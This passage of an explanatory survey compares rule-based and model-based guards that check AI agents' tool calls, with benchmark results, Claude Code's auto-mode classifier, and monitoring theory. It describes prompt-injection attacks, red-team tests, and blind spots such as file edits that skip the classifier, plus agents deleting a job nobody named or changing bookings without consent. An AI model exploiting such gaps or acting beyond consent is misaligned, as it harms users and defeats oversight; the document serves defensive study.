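| Changes that violated the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Average task success | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Tasks completed in all five attempts | 20.0% | 32.0% |
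| Runs completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% |

Much of the fall in violations comes from the agent making a third as many changes. It still completed more tasks, because a forbidden change leaves the airline's database in the wrong state and the benchmark then marks the task as failed. The gains for two, three and four successes in a row are statistically significant, but the gains in average success and in success on all five attempts are not. In the retail test, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% of changes, with no significant effect on task success. Over half of the remaining violations broke two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules.

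Yu and colleagues used their hand-written rules to decide what counted as a violation, so that the guard would not be graded by its own rules. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review a sample of about 160 calls from both tests. Its verdicts matched those of the hand-written rules on only about half of the calls. Of the 77 disagreements, 30 were Claude's mistakes about recorded facts and 3 were violations that the hand-written rules had missed. In another 43, the policy could be read in two ways, most often because it was unclear whether a customer's single "yes" covers several announced changes or only the first. If it covers them all, the unguarded airline agent's violation rate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%, while the guarded rate stays at 2.6%.

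Even when a rule faithfully matches its policy, the policy itself may not suit the work. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for each of its settings. Their banking policy allows payments only to recipients that the user named or that appear in the account's history. The compiled rules cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero, but they also refused a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. In the Slack setting, agents routinely act on links and channels they find while reading, and a similar rule cut the success rate on harmless tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%.

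Progent let 5.6% of attacks through when Yu and colleagues ran it on the same banking tasks with the same model. It derives its policy from the user's request, and a user who asks the agent to pay a bill doesn't say which account should receive the money. The company's policy restricted the recipient no matter how the user phrased the request. NOMOS's code is proprietary, so outsiders can inspect the published rules but cannot rerun the compiler.

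### What LeanGuard proves

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, wrote their guard in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their policies consist of permits, requirements and prohibitions, some of which refer to earlier events. For a proposed call in context *c*, the guard computes:

allow(*c*) = (at least one permit holds) and (every applicable requirement holds) and (no applicable prohibition holds) and (no check produced an error)

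The last condition makes the guard block a call when data is missing. Sankar and colleagues wrote a definition of each policy formula in temporal logic, separate from the program. They then proved that the program gives the answer the definition requires for every possible history. Lean checks the proofs once, when it builds the policy, so they add no delay to a tool call.

The proof therefore rules out bugs in how the guard evaluates a policy, but it doesn't show that the policy matches what the company wrote in prose. A language model drafted the τ²-bench rules and people corrected them, producing 45 rules in 583 lines. Two of these rules are stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and those two alone stopped 164 calls. The proof holds with or without them. It also assumes that the guard receives accurate facts, that every important call passes through it, and that a customer's words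 have been correctly recorded as consent.

Sankar and colleagues sort violating calls into five kinds, and a call can belong to more than one. The counts are for τ²-bench, where LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls.

| Kind | Example | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid invocation | Using a tool that belongs to the customer | 551 |
| State incompatibility | Cancelling a flight that has departed | 157 |
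| Temporal incompatibility | Cancelling a flight before looking up its details | 411 |
| Authorization failure | Changing an order without the customer's confirmation | 572 |
| Policy prohibition | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket, even with approval | 313 |

The agents ran on five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without a guard, they carried out at least 33 forbidden calls in 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard they carried out none, which was guaranteed because LeanGuard blocks calls using the same rules that define which ones are forbidden. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance.

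As a less circular measure, a language model checked each run against the original prose. The share of runs in which it found a violation fell from 9.7% to 6.5%. LeanGuard had allowed every call in the runs that were still flagged. Some of the flags were the language model's errors, but others concerned requirements that nobody had formalised, such as a limit on the total extra data a phone customer may buy.

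The second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against attackers. Direct attacks give the agent a malicious instruction, while indirect ones rely on prompt injection. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%, but success on harmless tasks also fell sharply, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

| DTap setting | Harmless tasks completed, before and after | Direct attacks that succeeded, before and after |
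|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0.0% | 55.0% → 0.0% |
| Computer files | 22.2% → 3.0% | No direct attacks |

The main reason is that Sankar and colleagues gave the agents read-only permission. Preventing an agent from making bookings, for example, stops every attack that needs a booking but also stops legitimate bookings. In the medical setting the guard even blocked patient registration, which accounts for 992 of the 1,918 harmless cases lost. Another 810 needed a change that nobody had authorised.

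Telecom is the fairest case for LeanGuard, because its harmless tasks rarely require changes and success on them held steady. The zeros for travel and finance show what a read-only agent can't do, but they are little evidence of how LeanGuard would perform with a policy that let customers book and trade. All 289 attacks that still succeeded, direct and indirect, involved no state-changing call. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false bill amount, and a guard on tool calls doesn't check replies.

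### Translating once, deciding many times

In NOMOS, LeanGuard and the version of AgentSpec with model-written rules, a model drafts the rules before deployment, and code applies them to each action. Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with a guard they built in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each change. Over 250 airline runs, the language-model guard made 347 model calls, and the average run took 37.1 seconds. NOMOS made no model calls and took about 3 microseconds per decision, and its average run took 21.3 seconds.

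Average task success was almost identical, at 47.6% with NOMOS and 47.2% with the verifier. The share of tasks completed in all five attempts was higher with the verifier, at 38.0% against 32.0%, but the difference wasn't significant. With only 50 tasks, a real advantage for the verifier could have gone undetected. When Yu and colleagues switched the verifier to a model they could run locally, that share fell to 16.0%, significantly below NOMOS. They compared only task success, so the experiment doesn't show which guard lets more violations through.

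Compiling the airline policy took 40 calls to a local model. Compiling it with a leading commercial model instead cost $1.02 and did not significantly improve task success. The same ten rules also worked with a different agent model, Llama-3.3-70B, without recompiling. They cut its violation rate from 86.9% to 7.1%, though the agent then made only 28 changes in 250 runs.

The drawback is that a translation error affects every later decision until someone corrects it. Reviewers can at least inspect the fixed rules, since NOMOS prints each of its ten airline rules beside the sentence it came from. To catch the basic-economy error, they would also need to know that the tool for changing flights can change cabins.

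## How does a learned guard decide, and how often is it wrong?

A company can have a language model read its policy, the user's request, or both each time the agent proposes an action, so nobody has to translate the policy into rules. The verifier that Yu and colleagues compared with NOMOS worked this way. Such a guard can handle wordings and situations that no rule-writer foresaw, but its mistakes are harder to find because it has no list of conditions to inspect. Developers have to estimate how often it is wrong by testing it on examples.

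Learned guards come in two main forms. A prompted LLM judge is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions, which a developer can rewrite in minutes. A fine-tuned guard model is further trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. It can be much smaller than a general-purpose model, but changing what it blocks usually takes new examples and more training.

### A guard model trained on tool calls

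Most guard models, including Llama Guard, classify the prompts and replies in a chat. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained one to judge tool calls. Their TS-Guard starts from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It reads the user's request, the run so far and the proposed call, and writes a short analysis. Then it answers three questions:

- Is the user's request harmful?
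- Is the call connected to an instruction that an attacker planted?
- Is the call safe, unsafe or somewhere in between?

The training set has 2,193 steps from recorded agent runs, each labelled with the right answers. Mou and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn more reward. The reward was 1 minus a third for each wrong answer, so a guard that rated a call correctly but wrongly connected it to an attack received two thirds. Training with this reward produced fewer false positives than rewarding the safety rating alone.

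The TS-Guard paper reports accuracy and recall on steps from three benchmarks: AgentHarm, which consists of harmful user requests, and AgentDojo and ASB, on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent. It counts the in-between steps as unsafe. The error rates in this table follow from the reported accuracy and recall.

| Guard | AgentHarm: missed / false positives | ASB: missed / false positives | AgentDojo: missed / false positives |
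|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 4% / 78% | 40% / 29% | 0% / 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 10% / 88% | 16% / 78% | 1% / 78% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19% / 18% | 85% / 8% | 78% / 4% |
| TS-Guard | 3% / 46% | 6% / 4% | 11% / 7% |

GPT-4o flagged every harmful step on AgentDojo, but it also flagged 62% of the harmless ones. Mou and colleagues found that a planted instruction anywhere in the history often made a guard flag the harmless steps around it. Llama Guard, by contrast, let most of the harmful calls through on both ASB and AgentDojo.

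TS-Guard did much better than the model it started from. Its ASB result overstates how well it handles new material, because 1,520 of its training steps came from other parts of that benchmark. None came from AgentDojo, so the 11% and 7% there are a better guide. On AgentHarm, TS-Guard flagged almost half of the safe steps. Some of those were probably harmless steps towards a harmful goal, where a false alarm matters little. The prompted models are old by now, and a current one might do better.

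### Three tiers in Claude Code's auto mode

The best documented learned guard in everyday use is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It is a prompted judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it in March 2026, and on Sonnet 5 according to a later version of Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*.

Most actions never reach the classifier. In one case from the company's incident log, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Suppose the agent had first read a settings file and edited a script. Auto mode would handle the four actions like this:

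1. **Reading the settings file** falls in the first tier, a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, plus any commands the user has chosen to allow. It runs at once.
2. **Editing the script** falls in the second tier, changes to files inside the project folder. It also runs at once, because version control lets the user review the edit later.
3. **Searching the cluster** is a shell command, so it goes to the third tier, the classifier, which should allow it.
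4. **Deleting the job** goes to the classifier too. It blocks the command, because the user never named that job and it could belong to someone else.

The third tier also covers web requests, external tools, file operations outside the project and launching sub-agents. The first two tiers are a rule-based guard, so how well they work depends on their lists. Many users have allowed every Python command for convenience, which would let an agent run almost anything unchecked. Auto mode therefore suspends such broad permissions but keeps narrow ones such as `npm test`. Anthropic warns that even a narrow permission can let a destructive argument through, and offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier.

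File edits in the second tier skip the classifier, but an agent can often use one to get the same effect as a risky command. *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, besthub.dev's second-hand summary of an outside stress test, reports that 93 of 253 state-changing actions skipped the classifier because they were file edits, and that auto mode missed every unsafe edit among them.

Checking every edit would close the gap but interrupt far more work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the guard in a joint trial with Anthropic. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) explains that a guard can step in when a risky change first appears, which blocks too many harmless changes, or wait until something runs or publishes the change, which leaves fewer chances to act. Anthropic has since moved towards a mix of the two. The classifier now checks edits to certain protected files, and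 it blocks a commit or push if the new code would send secrets outside the repository when it runs.

### The classifier's written criteria

The classifier's prompt has a fixed part and three parts that users can edit. The fixed part includes an instruction to judge an action by what it does, whatever the command looks like. If an agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier has to assess what the program does. A text pattern for `rm` misses `os.remove`, but a model that can interpret Python can recognise both as deletions.

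The first editable part describes the trusted environment. By default this is only the project and the remote repositories connected to it, and anything else counts as external. The other two parts are a list of actions to block and a list of exceptions. The classifier applies them in order:

1. **Block rules.** The March version had more than twenty, covering the destruction or leaking of data, weaker security, contact with untrusted code or services, and actions that skip review or affect other people.
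2. **Exceptions.** Installing a software package is fine if the project already lists it.
3. **The user's authorisation.** A request can clear an action that a rule would otherwise block, but only if it is specific. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, whereas "force-push this branch" does.

The classifier's criteria change often. In March it blocked pushes directly to a project's main branch, but later versions allow them. Any measured error rate therefore applies only to the version of the rules and the underlying model that were tested.

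### What the classifier reads

Claude Code shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own messages and the results its tools returned.

Removing the agent's messages prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to allow a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user approved it earlier. Removing tool results keeps planted instructions away from the classifier. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing instructions to send a project's secrets to a web address for "validation". The classifier doesn't see the file, but it can block the command based on the user's request and the fact that the command sends secrets to an unknown address.

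When Anthropic put the agent's messages and tool results back into the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on the test set of overeager actions. When it removed those and the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The ToolSafe results only partly support leaving tool results out. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B read the whole history and flagged most of the harmless steps on AgentDojo, but another general-purpose model, Qwen3-8B, flagged only about a quarter of them. TS-Guard read the same history and flagged 7%, so training is another way to reduce false alarms.

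The cost of leaving tool results out is that the classifier loses provenance. If the agent asks to delete job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether it came from a search of the cluster or whether the agent made it up. Later documentation describes more cases of this kind:

- **Deleting a folder whose name is in a variable.** The command `rm -rf "$VAR"` deletes whatever folder `VAR` names. If the name came from an earlier command's output, the classifier can't tell what would disappear. It blocks the command until the agent writes out the path or the user names it.
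- **Publishing code.** The agent can look up whether a repository is public, but the answer is a tool result and doesn't reach the classifier. The user has to state it.
- **Standing instructions.** The classifier will enforce "don't push" if the user has said so, but it rereads the conversation each time. When Claude Code shortens a long conversation, that message may disappear. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

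Anthropic has partly made up for this by giving the classifier selected facts in other ways. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for uncommitted changes and passes the result to the classifier. Developers can attach their own note to a tool result. The classifier now also receives the project's instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`.

The agent still reads all of its tool results, so an attacker can redirect it through them. A separate detector scans the results first and adds a warning if they look like an attack. To succeed, an attacker has to evade the detector or get the agent to act despite the warning, and then steer the agent to an action that the classifier rates as both safe and in line with the user's request.

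Apollo Research says that what to show a guard is still an open problem. A guard with too little context lacks details it needs, while too much context increases cost, delay and the risk of prompt injection, and models are less reliable on long inputs.

### Two stages and two kinds of error

The classifier runs in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word decision to block or allow the action, with instructions to "err on the side of blocking". If the model allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, the same model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second decision is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so Claude Code uses the reasoning stage only for the few that are flagged.

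Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions, never block new ones. It therefore has to lower the false-positive rate or leave it unchanged, and it has to raise the miss rate or leave that unchanged. If *m*₁ is the first stage's miss rate and *r* is the share of flagged harmful actions that the second stage releases, the combined miss rate is

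*m* = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *r*

For the overeager actions, *m*₁ is 6.6% and *m* is 17%, so *r* is about 11%. For the synthetic leaks, *r* is about 4%. The second stage released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged, so it can tell harmful actions from harmless ones, though imperfectly. The first stage alone would block one harmless action in 12, while the two stages together block one in 250.

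The 17% miss rate matters most to someone deciding whether to use auto mode, but it is also the least certain figure. It is based on about 9 misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out harm that nobody noticed. The synthetic leaks are more numerous, but they test how well the classifier recognises deliberate theft, which is usually more obvious than what overeager agents do.

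The false-positive rate depends on the setting too. A stress test summarised by besthub.dev used deliberately ambiguous permissions, and the rate rose from 9.2% for low-risk actions to 34.8% for high-risk ones. Ordinary programming contains few such cases, so these results are consistent with Anthropic's 0.4%. They suggest that a team doing risky infrastructure work would see many more wrongful blocks than the average user.

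### Why consent is harder to judge than danger

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised a dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. In others the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action.

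Danger is usually visible in the command, since a force-push overwrites history whoever runs it, but consent depends on how broadly a vague sentence is read, and people disagree about that too. Yu and colleagues, for example, couldn't settle whether an airline customer's single "yes" covered one change or several. Anthropic tried to fix the errors by rewording the prompt, but every version it tried did more harm than good. The ambiguity of consent may be why the second stage misses more, because a model that reasons at length has more chances to find something in the conversation that resembles approval.

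*Ajar* (2026) tested several defences for agents and found that auto mode's classifier relies heavily on the user's messages. The testers used instructions to make the agent propose particular calls. Auto mode allowed some calls and denied others when the instructions were in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before a conversation, but it allowed every call when the same instructions were in the user's message. This is mostly how the guard should work, since users may direct their own agents. However, a user who pastes in text from elsewhere may authorise actions without realising it.

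Sub-agents raise a related difficulty, because an agent's instruction to a sub-agent appears as a user's message, so everything in it looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the agent delegates it, while the classifier can still compare it with what the real user asked for. It checks the sub-agent's actions again when the work comes back, in case something the sub-agent read has redirected it.

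### What changed by August 2026

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, after a study in which auto mode stopped many more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. By November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes several changes to the classifier. The main one is a category of hard denials, which no request from the user can override. By default, the category covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and companies can add other actions. The classifier therefore doesn't have to judge whether the user consented to the actions where a mistake would do the most damage. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

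The classifier also gets more context about the environment, such as whether a push would go to a public or a private repository. A push that is routine for a private repository can be a leak if it goes to a public one.

Apollo Research tested the effect of these changes by inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions over two weeks, including data theft and a range of other failures. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it with attacks Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to attacks Anthropic had seen.

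Apollo designed its attacks to expose weaknesses, and Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. The 7% also doesn't update the 17% figure, which concerns overeager agents, because Apollo's attacks were malicious. Anthropic gave no new false-positive rate with the August results, so the hardening's effect on wrongful blocks is unknown.

In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the guard, since only 0.09% succeeded against the newest Claude models without it. The figures for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with its Auto-review mode on. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

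### Google's semantic governance policies

Google Cloud offers a learned guard for companies that build their own agents, called semantic governance, which was still in preview in November 2026. A gateway between the agent and its model intercepts each tool call the model proposes. A second language model then checks that the call matches what the user asked for and that it complies with rules the company has written in plain English. If either check fails, the gateway replaces the call with a denial message.

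The judge uses each rule as written, without translating it into a policy language, so translation errors like the one in the compiled basic-economy rule can't occur. But it has to interpret the rule again for every call, and its interpretation may vary.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes Google's example of an agent for a finance team. Its one rule says that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses before they are public. The judge gives three verdicts:

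- An email with the results to the company's controller complies with the rule, so it goes out.
- An email to an outside investor breaks the rule, and the judge blocks it.
- A planning document contains hidden text telling the agent to delete a folder of drafts. The rule doesn't cover deletion, but the user never asked for it, so the intent check blocks the call.

Google Cloud's judge receives the user's request, the company's rules, the chat history, the list of available tools and the proposed call. Auto mode's classifier receives much less. Google's approach suits rules that depend on earlier events, such as its example of allowing shipments only to addresses the agent has already validated. But a longer history gives an attacker or the agent more opportunity to influence the judge, and Google Cloud doesn't describe any filtering of that history.

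Google Cloud advises against giving the judge vague rules such as "Make sure not to create servers that are too expensive", because the model does better with exact limits. Its recommended version lists two permitted regions and two forbidden server types, and sets a maximum of 72 hours. A rule-based guard like Progent could check all of these exactly, with almost no computation. For rules this precise, the main benefit of using a language model is that the company doesn't have to write code.

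In another of Google's examples, a rule forbids an agent to start a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The user writes that the manager has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign. Google Cloud presents this as correct behaviour, but the judge has only the user's word that the manager approved. It would give the same verdict if the user were lying or mistaken. A company that cares about the approval should have the guard look it up in a record that the user can't edit.

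Google Cloud's documentation gives no error rates. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes, says that verdicts may vary because a language model produces them, and recommends using the product alongside other controls. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a mode that records verdicts without blocking anything, which companies can run first to measure the false-positive rate on their own traffic. Misses are harder to find because someone has to review the calls that the judge allowed. The product also can't evaluate streamed responses, which the model sends piece by piece as it writes them.

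### Rules inside a judge, and a judge inside rules

Both products contain written rules, and both leave it to a model to decide whether a rule applies. The entries in auto mode's block list are sentences that a model interprets, although the list has an order of precedence and exceptions, much like a rule-based policy. Users can't override a hard denial, but it still depends on the model recognising that an action amounts to a leak, and the model can miss a case. Anthropic notes that an individual developer's exception can override one of the company's ordinary block rules. For actions that must never run, it recommends a deny rule in the permission system, which blocks matching calls before they reach the classifier.

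Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, also has a two-stage classifier, which runs after the fixed permission rules listed on its documentation page *Auto Mode*. The classifier uses whichever fast model the user has configured, so Anthropic's error rates are a poor guide to its performance.

JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), feeds a learned model's answers into a rule. Before deployment, a language model turns a company's policy into yes-or-no questions, a logical formula that combines the answers, and code that checks facts in the records, such as dates and amounts. At run time, a fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters estimates the probability of "yes" for each question that depends on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. An answer counts as "no" only if that probability is at most 5%, and the formula then determines the verdict.

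Like auto mode's second stage, the threshold avoids many false alarms but lets more violations through. If the model estimates a 10% chance that the customer asked for a change, the guard still treats the change as requested. The developers also dropped questions whose answers indicated a violation with high confidence on more than a tenth of a tool's calls in trial runs, including 17 questions for the airline policy. This also reduces false alarms, but if a dropped question was the only one covering part of the policy, the guard no longer checks that part.

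On simulated telecom support, all eight agents completed more tasks in all three attempts with JevAct, with an average gain of 16.9 percentage points. Much of that gain may come from a separate check that stops agents from giving up too early. On the airline tasks, where only the guard on changes was active, four of six agents improved on the same measure and two got worse. These scores measure completed tasks, not how many violations the guard missed. JevAct is also a weak barrier by design, because after rejecting two attempts at a change, it lets the agent's next proposal through unchecked.

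## Why can every step be allowed and the outcome still be harmful?

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) compare two banking runs from AgentDojo. The agent makes the same three calls in both.

| Call | Legitimate run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Returns a supplier's invoice | Returns an email with a planted order to pay "the March difference" |
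| `get_transactions` | Returns past payments, including the supplier's account number | Returns the same history |
| `send_money` | Pays the supplier's account | Pays an account number that appears only in the email |

The agent needs all three tools for legitimate tasks, so a guard that judges calls one at a time has no reason to refuse any of them. The harmful final call differs from a legitimate one only in where the account number came from, which the guard can't tell from the number itself.

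### The argument against stateless checks

A fixed list of approved payees would stop the second transfer without any memory, but only if someone knows the right payees before the run starts. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent learns the payee and the amount only by reading the transaction history. A stateless policy written beforehand must therefore either allow payments of any amount to any account or forbid the refund.

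The argument holds for any two actions *a* and *b* where one honest task needs *a*, another needs *b*, and running *a* followed by *b* does harm. When the agent proposes *b*, a stateless check gets the same input whether or not *a* has run. It must either allow *b*, which lets the harmful sequence through, or block *b*, which makes the second honest task fail.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves as a lemma that the outcome can be harmful even when every step is allowed, and traces the idea to work on access control from 1998. The proof does not depend on how the check decides, so it applies both to written rules and to an LLM judge that reads only the proposed call.

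In one example, an agent is diagnosing a failed software deployment. It is allowed to select a version of the code that nobody has reviewed, record a review, and direct customers' traffic to that version. If it does all three in that order, no harm follows. If it skips the review, customers get unreviewed code, even though the last action is the same in both cases.

Zhu and Wang also built 48 cases in which an agent's plan strays from the authorised task, each with a harmless counterpart. A fixed list of permitted actions let 33 of the 48 reach a forbidden state. Their system, which checks every change of plan and every action against the run so far, let none through and completed all the harmless counterparts. They chose the cases to fit the problem, so the figures don't show how often it arises in practice.

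### When two runs leave the same record

A guard with memory can treat the two histories differently, but only if they look different in its record. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines two runs as indistinguishable to an observer who makes the same observations in both. Suppose the observer can detect events *p* and *r* but not *e*. A run in which *e* happens at the second step then looks the same as one in which it never happens. A guard that can't detect *e* must treat the two runs alike, whether it uses rules or a learned model.

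Records can also overlap without being identical. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states the limit for that case. Let *P*₀ be the probability distribution of the records that harmless runs leave, and *P*₁ the distribution for harmful runs. The total variation distance between them, TV, is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if no record could come from both. A guard's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful runs it blocks and the share of harmless runs it allows. It can't exceed ½ + ½TV, which means that

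miss rate + false-positive rate ≥ 1 − TV

If what the guard sees has the same distribution in harmful and harmless runs, its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to at least 100%. A guard that catches 80% of harmful runs therefore also flags at least 80% of harmless ones.

Xu tested this on conversations with an assistant that serves several customers and sometimes gives one customer's data to another. In one set, a coin toss decided which of two equally plausible values was the customer's own, so nothing in the conversation showed whether data had leaked. Nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, did no better than chance, and the theorem implies that no later model could do better.

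In another set, every leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9%, or 83.8% when told what to check. A better model or prompt can therefore help only when the evidence is in the record.

Designers partly choose what the record contains. Claude Code's classifier, for instance, doesn't receive tool results, so it couldn't tell the two banking runs apart by provenance. Zhu and Wang tested a guard that recorded every earlier action, and it still let through 11 harmful cases. Those violations depended on facts outside its record, such as resource limits or a mid-run policy change.

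### Safety properties and the guards that enforce them

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor that watches a program step by step and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every run that violates it does so after a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does afterward can undo the violation.

"Never pay an account that no lookup has returned" is a safety property, because the violation happens at the payment. "Pay every invoice eventually" is not a safety property, because the agent could always pay an unpaid invoice later.

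Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, a starting state, and transitions that say which actions it accepts in each state and where they lead. One example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file:

1. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", where it accepts every action.
2. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to the state "file read".
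3. In that state it accepts anything except a send. If the program tries to send a message, the automaton has no transition for it and stops the program.

For the banking rule, the state would be the set of account numbers that lookups have returned so far. Many agent guards return an error message instead of ending the run. According to Schneider, adding that option doesn't let a monitor enforce any more policies.

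A guard can't enforce some safety properties because it doesn't control the event that breaks them. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a resource is broken at a definite moment, but the guard can't stop time from passing. It can, however, enforce a rule against exporting data more than 24 hours after the owner consented, because it only has to block the export.

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied monitors with more options, called edit automata, which can suppress or insert actions. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions, letting the program continue as if they had run, and release them once the series is valid. It can therefore enforce rules about whole transactions, which may be invalid halfway through but valid at the end. For example, if a travel-booking agent must never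 leave a customer without a flight, the guard could hold the cancellation of the old booking until the agent proposes the new one, then carry out both.

A monitor can hold back an action until it has seen later steps only if those steps don't depend on the action's result. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, see what the program does with the reply, and then decide not to send it, because an outside recipient has to get the email before replying. Language-model agents will often run into this limit because they read the result of each call before choosing the next.

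Both kinds of automaton judge one run at a time, but some policies concern several runs. For example, a policy may forbid one customer's data from influencing another customer's answer. Checking this requires knowing what the answer would have been with different data. Schneider concludes that no monitor of single runs can enforce exactly that policy. Xu's results are consistent with this. Models stayed at chance when told to imagine a second run with different data, but reached 90.0% when given a real second run and a rule for comparing the two.

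### Five kinds of harmful sequence

Harmful sequences differ in what a guard has to remember to recognise them.

| Kind | Harmless | Harmful | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | The customer confirms a change, then the agent makes it | The agent makes the change first | Earlier events and their order |
| Bad provenance | The payee comes from the account history | The payee comes from an email's text | The source of each value |
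| Accumulation past a limit | Three refunds of 400, with a daily limit of 1,500 | A fourth refund of 400 | A running total |
| Elapsed time | An export 12 hours after consent that lasts 24 | The same export after 48 hours | Reliable timestamps |
| Harm spread over sessions or agents | Two hospital agents order drugs that are safe together | Each orders a drug that is safe alone but not with the other | The combined records of both agents |

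Rules about order are the easiest to write. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) applied them to household robots controlled by a language model. "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" becomes `! is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer)`, where `!` means "not" and `U` means "until". The system turns the formula into an automaton that checks each action. Agents also break such rules without an attacker. In customer-service tests of LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues counted 338 blocked calls in which an agent tried to change something without the customer's confirmation.

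Whoever sets a limit on a total must decide what counts towards it. In *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for authorisation rules that can depend on earlier actions, every attempt the guard allows counts, even if the tool then fails. This is the cautious choice, but a few failed refunds could use up the limit and block a legitimate one.

Kekatos and colleagues tested the 24-hour consent rule on a log they wrote themselves, because none of the three agent-security benchmarks they examined records timestamps. Without timestamps, a timely export and a late one would be impossible to tell apart. In their log, the same export passed 12 hours after consent, failed at 48 hours, and passed again after fresh consent.

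Harm spread over sessions or agents is the hardest to detect, because each record can be complete and still not show it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares a guard that watches each agent separately to one that reads each message separately. If one agent directs the others, its record is the natural place to look, since it contains every request that agent sent. But a company can combine only the records it controls, so an outside agent's side of the work stays hidden.

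This kind of harm can also happen without an attacker. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) covers faults that arise when several agents work at once, such as a value that changes between two reads. A monitor can detect these faults from the history of operations if that history includes the other agents' actions.

### Why stricter step checks are no cure

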